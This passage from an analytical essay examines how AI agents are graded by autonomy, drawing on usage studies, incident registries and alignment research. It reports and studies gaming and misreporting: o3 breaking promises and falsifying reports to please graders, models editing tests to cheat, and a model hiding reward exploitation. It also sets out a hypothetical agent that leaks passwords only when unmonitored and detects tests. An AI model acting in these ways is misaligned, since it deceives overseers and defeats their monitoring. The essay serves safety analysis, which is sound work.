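| Perplexity Comet, a web browser | L4–L5 | It carries on without the user once it has a request |
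| HubSpot Breeze, a builder of business agents | L1–L3 during design, L5 in use | The user configures the agent, and then events such as a change in a database can trigger it |

A range is more accurate than a single grade, but a buyer learns less from it about any particular session. Staufer and colleagues point out that one chat window can both answer questions and act on the web, so users may not anticipate which request will have real consequences. The design phase of an agent builder can also mislead, because a person who carefully approves every setting at L1 may be creating an agent that nobody monitors.

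The researchers also assigned the levels from public documents and product demos, without testing how the agents behaved. Developers disclose little that would help compare these levels with risk. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and impact. They found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and nothing about testing by outsiders for 23. Twenty products have a documented way to pause or stop the agent, but four that act autonomously, including Breeze, do not.

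Outsiders have the least safety information about the kinds of product that reach L5. The share of missing safety entries is 44% for chat products, 60% for browser agents and 66% for business platforms. This doesn't show that developers neglect safety as autonomy rises, because many of the chat products come from large AI companies that publish long safety reports anyway, and a developer may have run tests without publishing them.

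### A million actions scored for risk and autonomy

Developers can see far more than they publish. For its February 2026 study, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent that a customer had built on Claude. Claude scored every call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk of 1 means that nothing bad would follow if the action went wrong, and 10 means that it could do substantial harm. Low autonomy means that the agent appears to be following explicit instructions, and high autonomy that it is operating independently. The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. These are some of the groups they list:

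| What the agent was doing | Average autonomy | Average risk |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that a computer system was healthy | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Hiding code that steals access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |

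The reminders and the medical records show that a highly autonomous agent can do low-stakes work and a closely directed one can do higher-stakes work. This supports grading autonomy and risk separately.

Across the ten groups that Anthropic lists, autonomy and risk scores have a correlation of about −0.47, but this doesn't establish that risk generally falls as autonomy rises. The groups were listed because they scored high on one measure or the other, and such selection tends to create a negative correlation. A college that admits people for either sport or music will find that many of its best athletes are poor musicians, even if the talents are unrelated in the wider population. In the plot of all the groups, few score high on both measures, but high risk was rare at every level of autonomy.

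About 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8%, or about 8,000 actions, appeared irreversible. The true share involving a person is probably below 73%, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. People seemed to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps.

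The study covers customers of only one provider, and nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering. Claude produced both scores, so if it misread a situation, both could be wrong. Some of the actions were probably simulated. Anthropic can't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades went through, and it suspects that many of the riskiest calls came from security tests. The researchers could also see only isolated calls, so in the invoice case from Hossain and colleagues' experiment, each step might have scored low even though the steps together broke the user's rule.

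Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, and measured how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by its user. The median stayed at about 45 seconds, with little change, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then declined somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause. These figures are running times, so they aren't comparable with METR's measure of task difficulty.

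Experienced users turned on full automatic approval more often, but they also interrupted Claude more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but a new user who can refuse an action at the approval prompt has less need to interrupt, and experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study didn't measure how many harmful mistakes either group let through.

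Claude also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. A rater who looked only at the approval setting would miss these pauses. Nobody has shown, however, that Claude pauses at the right moments.

### Causing, predicting and multiplying harm

"More autonomy means more risk" could mean any of these:

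- **Autonomy causes failures.** The same agent doing the same job goes wrong more often at a higher level.
- **Autonomy predicts harm.** Among the agents people use, those with higher grades do more harm, whatever the reason.
- **Autonomy multiplies harm.** Once an agent has gone wrong, the mistake is more likely to do damage, or does more of it, at a higher level.

*Defining AI Agents* states that harmful behaviour becomes more likely as agents gain autonomy. This could mean that agents with higher autonomy grades tend to cause more harm, or that giving an agent more autonomy makes it more likely to cause harm. The second claim can be true when the first is false. Suppose a hospital lets its reminder agent run freely but has a nurse approve everything its medication agent does. The medication agent may still cause the worst accidents, so a low autonomy grade would predict more harm in that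 hospital, even though removing the nurse would make things worse. An insurer could use the prediction to set a price, but a manager who used it to decide how much supervision to provide would wrongly remove the nurse.

Anthropic's scores are relevant to only a small part of the second claim. They show that autonomy is an unreliable guide to how serious a mistake could be. They don't measure how often mistakes happened or how many did damage, because the risk score is a judgement about what would follow if an action went wrong. The company also reports that Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. These figures don't clearly count against the first claim, because the models and the product were changing at the same time.

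Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, put the third claim into a formula for the expected loss from a decision:

P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability of a failure, P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm at automation level A, and E[S | H] is the average severity of that harm. Automation affects only the middle term, so the formula assumes that the first claim is false. It also assumes that automation doesn't affect severity, which fits an agent that makes one bad payment better than one that repeats the mistake until somebody notices.

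Srivastava and Sah's main example, which is of the second kind, is the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of faulty software. They calculate that closer oversight would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million. This figure assumes that a failure under that oversight would have had a 15% chance of causing harm. They describe what a proper test would require but leave the test to future research.

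Experiments on reviewers come closer to measuring the middle term. In Yan's study, people who had to approve every action let through about 40% of the overreaching ones. An unsupervised assistant would have carried out all of them, so removing approval would multiply the overreaching actions that take effect by about 2.5. If reviewers catch a share c of mistakes, the multiplier is 1/(1 − c), which is 10 for reviewers who catch 90% and 1 for reviewers who approve everything. The harm added by moving up a level therefore depends on how good the supervision was at the lower level, which the grade doesn't record.

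### Incidents by level of autonomy

Two studies from 2026 link autonomy grades to incidents. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, catalogued 487 public reports of events involving agents. In 336 of these, a system built on generative AI had itself acted. They graded the autonomy of each system and recorded whether it had harmed anyone or whether somebody had only demonstrated that it could:

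| Autonomy in the event | Reports | Reports of actual harm | Share | Adjusted share, all 487 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 | 8% | 42% |
| Needs approval | 25 | 2 | 8% | 41% |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 40 | 24% | 34% |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 32 | 54% | 45% |

Much of the rise from 8% to 54% reflects how the events became public, so it is weaker evidence that autonomy predicts harm than it looks. Security researchers often publish a weakness before anyone exploits it, and such reports almost never involve actual harm. They make up 92% of the reports about assistants but only 44% of those about fully autonomous systems. If every group had the same mix of sources, the shares would no longer rise steadily, as the last column shows.

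The adjusted figures don't show that autonomy is harmless either. The deletion of a database may become public because it did damage, so holding the source of a report constant can hide a real effect. The group that needs approval also includes very few reports from actual use. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, warn against treating either set of figures as the effect of autonomy.

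Both sets of figures also leave out how many agents were in use. The 54% is the share of reported events that did harm, not the share of fully autonomous agents that did. Thirty-two harmful events would be alarming among 1,000 agents, but not among a million. Companies also don't reliably report their own incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the involved companies' filings to the American financial regulator, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents there.

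Another problem is that the raters graded autonomy by the most independent action the system took during the event, so an agent that bypassed an approval step could get a higher grade because it had misbehaved. To test whether grades predict harm, someone would have to assign them before anything goes wrong.

Wang and colleagues also graded the autonomy of systems at the moment of failure. They found 453 incidents at low autonomy and 242 at high autonomy, and all twelve failure types occurred in both groups. They conclude that lowering autonomy changes how a deployment fails rather than whether it fails. The evidence is too weak to support this conclusion, because closer supervision could prevent nine failures out of ten and all twelve types might still appear in a large enough collection.

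Their cases are better evidence about how harm happens. At low autonomy, Microsoft's Copilot falsely described a journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on, and the false claims returned after a correction. At high autonomy, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. Another agent removed a stranger from a waiting list while exploring a booking system, and couldn't restore the person's place. An approval step before these actions would have given someone a chance to prevent the harm. This supports the third claim in individual cases but doesn't measure the size of the multiplier.

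But serious harm doesn't require autonomy. The low-autonomy incidents include the suicide of a 14-year-old boy who had become intensely attached to a companion chatbot by talking with it. His family's lawsuit alleged that the chatbot had fuelled the attachment. In the misconfigured tests of 2026, the danger came from an internet connection that the documents ruled out, and an accurate autonomy grade wouldn't have revealed that connection.

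As of December 2026, no published study seems to have graded agents in advance and then compared their incidents with how much people used them. Such a study could test the claim about prediction. To test the other two claims, a developer could run one agent on copies of real systems, randomly assign tasks to run with or without approval, and count how many mistakes it made and how many took effect. If harmful mistakes got through in 1 task in 1,000 with approval and 2 in 1,000 without, each group would need about 23,500 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few universities could pay for that many reviewed tasks, but Anthropic used 500,000 Claude Code sessions to compare how often Claude and its users stopped the work.

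## What a system is trying to do

The main objection to replacing Bostrom's labels with grades for autonomy, action space, time horizon and veto points is that none of these grades describes what a system is trying to do. They would therefore miss an agent that misbehaves only when it expects not to be monitored. A trial that compares the number of mistakes an agent makes with and without approval could miss it too.

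### Two agents with identical grades

Suppose an accounting firm runs two agents that back up its clients' files every night. Each works alone for three hours, can copy files and send them over the internet, and needs a person's approval to delete anything. One is trying only to finish the backup, while the other is trying to collect the clients' passwords, which it sends out only at weekends, when nobody reads the logs. An inspector who visits on a weekday would give both agents the same grades for autonomy and affordances.

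What a system is trying to do, or its aim, here means the result its choices keep favouring as circumstances change. This doesn't have to involve feelings. If the firm started reading the logs on Saturdays and the disloyal agent moved its copying to Sundays, that change would be better evidence of the agent's aim than any single night's log.

The objection has three premises:

1. Systems with the same grades can have different aims.
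2. A difference in aims can make one system far more dangerous than another.
3. The type labels carry information about aims that the grades leave out.

Premise 1 is almost automatically true of most scales, because they grade roles, tools and working hours. DeepMind's level 5 is an exception if its circular definition makes alignment a requirement. The two agents' planning horizons might also differ, since the disloyal agent may want the passwords to use next year, but a rater can't tell that from a log. Their veto points are formally the same, since both agents have a stop button, but the disloyal one has a reason to leave a copy of itself where the button doesn't reach.

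More testing may not help, because its value depends on how often a disloyal agent mistakes a test for ordinary work. Suppose that 1 in 20 such agents is disloyal. If disloyal agents always recognise a test, they pass as often as loyal ones, so an agent that has passed 300 tests still has a 1 in 20 chance of being disloyal. If they fail to recognise 1% of tests and misbehave in those, the probability that a disloyal agent passes all 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean record then lowers the chance that an agent is disloyal to about 1 in 390.

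Premise 2 is true only if the agents have enough opportunity. An agent's aims affect how likely it is to leak the passwords, while its access limits the damage it can do. If the firm blocks every outgoing connection except the one to its backup server, the disloyal agent can collect passwords but has nowhere to send them. Defenders of grades can therefore reply that people can limit harm without finding out what a system is trying to do.

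That limit is less secure against the disloyal agent, however, which has a reason to look for flaws in the block or to talk an employee into lifting it. The loyal agent might never discover those flaws. Aims can therefore change a system's real action space as well as what it does within that space.

### What the labels convey about goals

The best case for premise 3 is that Bostrom's labels indicate where a system's goals come from and when it stops. A genie gets its goals from people and stops after completing each one, a sovereign sets its own within its mandate and never finishes, and a tool may have no goals. Two agents could both work unsupervised at L5 on the user-role scale, one following a list of orders and the other doing whatever it judges worthwhile, but only the second fits the description of a sovereign. Some people who find this distinction useful avoid the labels mainly because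 "genie" sounds unprofessional, but that isn't a reason to reject the distinction.

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, a page from a reference site on AI alignment, lists reasons why a genie might be easier to make safe than a sovereign:

- A genie can ask its user questions before and during a task, provided that it notices when something is ambiguous.
- It needs only enough power for the task, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could.
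- Its task has an end, after which more effort doesn't make the result any better.
- Describing one task safely, such as curing cancer without killing the patients, may be easier than describing everything people value.

On this account, choosing a genie might turn an "impossibly difficult" problem into an "insanely difficult" one. But users face the temptation to misuse a genie for as long as they have it, whereas a sovereign's makers face that temptation mainly during development.

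In the comments, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about how much safety this adds. Christiano imagines modifying a safe genie so that it consults a person only occasionally and otherwise acts on its prediction of what the person would have told it. He argues that this change would add a risk of catastrophe only if the predictions were badly wrong, and that even a weak understanding of people is enough to predict that they wouldn't order their own deaths. He also argues that an unmodified genie would be at a huge disadvantage, because it needs a person for every medium-term or long-term decision.

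Yudkowsky expects a cautious genie that makes a burrito to be much easier to build than a system that predicts everything people would object to. A system that looks for plans people would approve might also find one that would kill them but that they would approve by mistake.

The label "genie" combines the source of a system's goals with how often someone gives it a command. In Christiano's example, the modified genie still gets its goals from people, but it consults a person only one time in 100 and otherwise acts alone. Autonomy scales can grade how often people are involved, but a profile would need a separate entry for where the goals come from.

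### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) argues that people could get the benefits of superintelligence from a large collection of services, each performing tasks limited in scope and duration. His main example is translation. A system might translate better with extensive knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but if its developers optimise it for quality and efficiency, it will use its computing power on the text and not on plans for the world. Drexler compares this to vehicle design, where a car optimised for racing cannot carry a busload of passengers.

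The argument relies on two of Bostrom's own ideas. The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that many different final goals would give a system reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Drexler points out that instrumental convergence applies only to goals of indefinite scope and duration. The orthogonality thesis implies that a superintelligent system could have the goal of translating one sentence, in which case acquiring a power station would only waste time.

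A goal can be narrow in subject without being bounded. Drexler reports Marvin Minsky's observation that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could justify turning every available resource into chess-playing machinery. Bostrom similarly argued that a system told to make exactly one million paperclips may keep acquiring resources to check its count, because it can never be certain that it counted correctly. A deadline removes most of this incentive, because a system with ten seconds to translate a sentence has no time to build anything. To be bounded in Drexler's sense, a task needs limits on time and resources as well as on its subject.

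These limits come in degrees. A task can last ten seconds or ten years, and use one computer or a thousand. "Build a railway to the coast" is a command for a genie, but it is much closer to a sovereign's mandate than "translate this sentence" is. Drexler's argument therefore supports grading how bounded a system's tasks are at least as well as it supports keeping the labels.

Drexler doesn't claim that every service would be safe. If someone gave a system full access to the internet and had it maximise the money in certain accounts, it might bet on a fall in share prices and then crash a power grid to cause one.

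### What training adds to the design

A label can describe the task people gave a system even when the system is aiming at something else. A system labeled a "tool" may pursue goals even though nobody built it to do so.

"Oracle" is even less specific, since it covers both tools and constrained agents. *Superintelligence 15* quotes Yudkowsky's old argument that any powerful oracle needs goals, because reaching an answer requires it to decide what to find out and how to think.

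Training can strengthen traits that nobody asked for. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a small artificial policy whose reward depends only on the quality of its actions. A trait that went with quality became more common during training, although the reward never mentioned it, and a trait that went with poor quality became rarer. The paper tracks such changes with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is

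Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, w is the answer's reward, and a bar marks an average. Suppose that half of a chatbot's answers flatter the user. The developers reward only helpfulness, but the flattering answers happen to be more helpful, so they earn an average reward of 1.2 and the others earn 0.8. The covariance of z and w is 0.1 and the average reward is 1. If answers of each kind become more common in proportion to their reward, the share of flattering answers rises from 50% to 60% in one round.

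A model can also conceal what it has learned. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model that exploits flaws in the software that scores answers during training, and hides that it does so. They built it as a copy of a model that four teams had investigated in an exercise, so that other researchers could practise uncovering hidden aims. Used as an ordinary chatbot, it would be classed as an oracle, and that label would not reveal what it was doing.

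### Measuring whether a model tries to please its grader

The best evidence that a system's aims can change while its deployment stays the same comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI studied OpenAI's o3 model at four points in a single run of reinforcement learning, in which automated graders score a model's attempts and training reinforces whatever scores well. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

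A *reward-seeker* does what it believes its grader rewards. It behaves exactly like a model that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about the grader:

1. They generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and transcripts in which OpenAI's grader prefers one style of code and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership or users, prefers the opposite style.
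2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used the style.

The team's accompanying post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, calls the difference the "grader gap":

Grader gap = rate of style f when the grader prefers f and the other party prefers its opposite − rate of f when the preferences are swapped

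If one copy used double quotes in 70% of its programs and the other in 40%, the gap would be 30 points. The opposing party is necessary because a model that learned only the grader's preferences might assume that users share them, and write code that way to help them. The documents described only what each party rewards, not how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late versions of o3, whichever party opposed the grader. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict in the documents was between two other parties. The training therefore seems to have made the model more responsive to graders specifically, rather than to authority in general.

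The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete its task only by using it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
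| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

The two late copies had the same tools, task and supervisor, so they would get the same grades, yet one broke its promise nearly ten times as often as the other. Strictly, they differ in what they believe, not in what they want, since both seem to be trying to please the grader. The evidence that aims changed is that the gap grew during training. Bostrom's labels wouldn't have shown that change either, because a coding agent that finishes its task and stops is a genie at both points in training.

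The result also weakens the inference that a system trained on bounded tasks will have bounded aims. Coding tasks have an end, but training on graded tasks seems to have given o3 a tendency that carries over from one task to the next. Drexler was right that reinforcement learning doesn't have to produce reward-seekers, because a reward is a signal that shapes a system and not necessarily something the system values. Højmark and colleagues agree that a model can earn high rewards without representing reward. But a model that can work out what its grader rewards may learn to aim for that.

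The researchers checked their method on models whose tendencies they knew more about. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models that learned to cheat at coding tasks by editing the tests. In one style comparison, the average grader gap was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original. This fits Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had become more inclined to cheat than Kimi K2.5. The method did less well with a model the researchers had trained to please users. That model leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

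The o3 evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. It also can't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or to protect another aim, such as avoiding modification. The difference matters because a model with another aim has no reason to keep pleasing its graders once they can no longer affect it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives similar to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible and carry different risks.

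Real systems may also be less consistent than the disloyal agent. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current models that write the expected answers straight into their code or play down problems to score well, but calls this misalignment "still somewhat incoherent". If a model seeks approval in one setting and ignores it in another, no single description of its aim will be accurate.

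### Could aims have a grade of their own?

The existing dimensions of goal complexity and goal-directedness indicate how complicated a system's aims are and how strongly it pursues them, but not what those aims are. Stealing passwords, for example, can be as complicated as backing up files. A grade for aims would have to record which results a system favours.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, offer a way to measure *propensities*, which are what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. More capability makes success more likely, but a system can have too much or too little of a propensity. Suppose that it has to choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average, at $15. A reckless system takes the chance of $500 and an overcautious one takes the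 $10. The researchers therefore model success as

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the propensity, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, a is how sharply the probability of success falls outside that range, and A sets the peak to 1. The probability is high between the limits and about one half at each limit. Because the suitable range depends on the task, a system with a higher grade may be safer on one task and more dangerous on another, which makes propensities awkward to include in a profile.

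The researchers used prompts to push six model families towards or away from four traits: preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and readiness to answer questions beyond their knowledge. Estimates from one set of tasks predicted behaviour on others, and predictions were better when they included both capabilities and propensities. However, these traits are mild, and a model has little reason to hide one such as a preference for red.

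*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to 28 propensities, including the need for power and Machiavellianism, on a scale from −3 to +3. The researchers had one AI write more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions, each meant to suit a certain range of the scale, and a second AI judge the range without seeing the first AI's target. The two ranges matched exactly for 30.5% of questions and were within one level at both ends for 83.2%. This comparison checks the questions, which the researchers haven't yet used to measure the need for power in any system.

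Even with perfect questions, the disloyal agent would be hard to detect, because it would choose whatever answers a harmless system would give. Højmark and colleagues saw something similar when they described a grader's preferences to models directly. One model gave the answer its developers would want, but it reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The test was meant to detect this motive.

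Changing a model's beliefs through training avoids some of this problem, but it takes many training runs. The coding-style measurements alone needed 36 trained copies of each version of o3. Outsiders can't use the method unless the developer lets them train the model, and it detects only the aims that testers think to look for. A small gap could mean either that the model doesn't aim to please graders or that it failed to absorb the documents. More capable models might detect that a belief was planted and hide how they would act on it.

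A rater could still record the evidence without turning it into a grade, for example as "78-point grader gap on promise-keeping, late version of o3". The entry would need to name the model version and the kind of task, since a model may try to please users in conversation and graders in programming. A large gap would give the accounting firm a good reason to block an agent's outgoing connections, but a small gap wouldn't be a good reason to unblock them.
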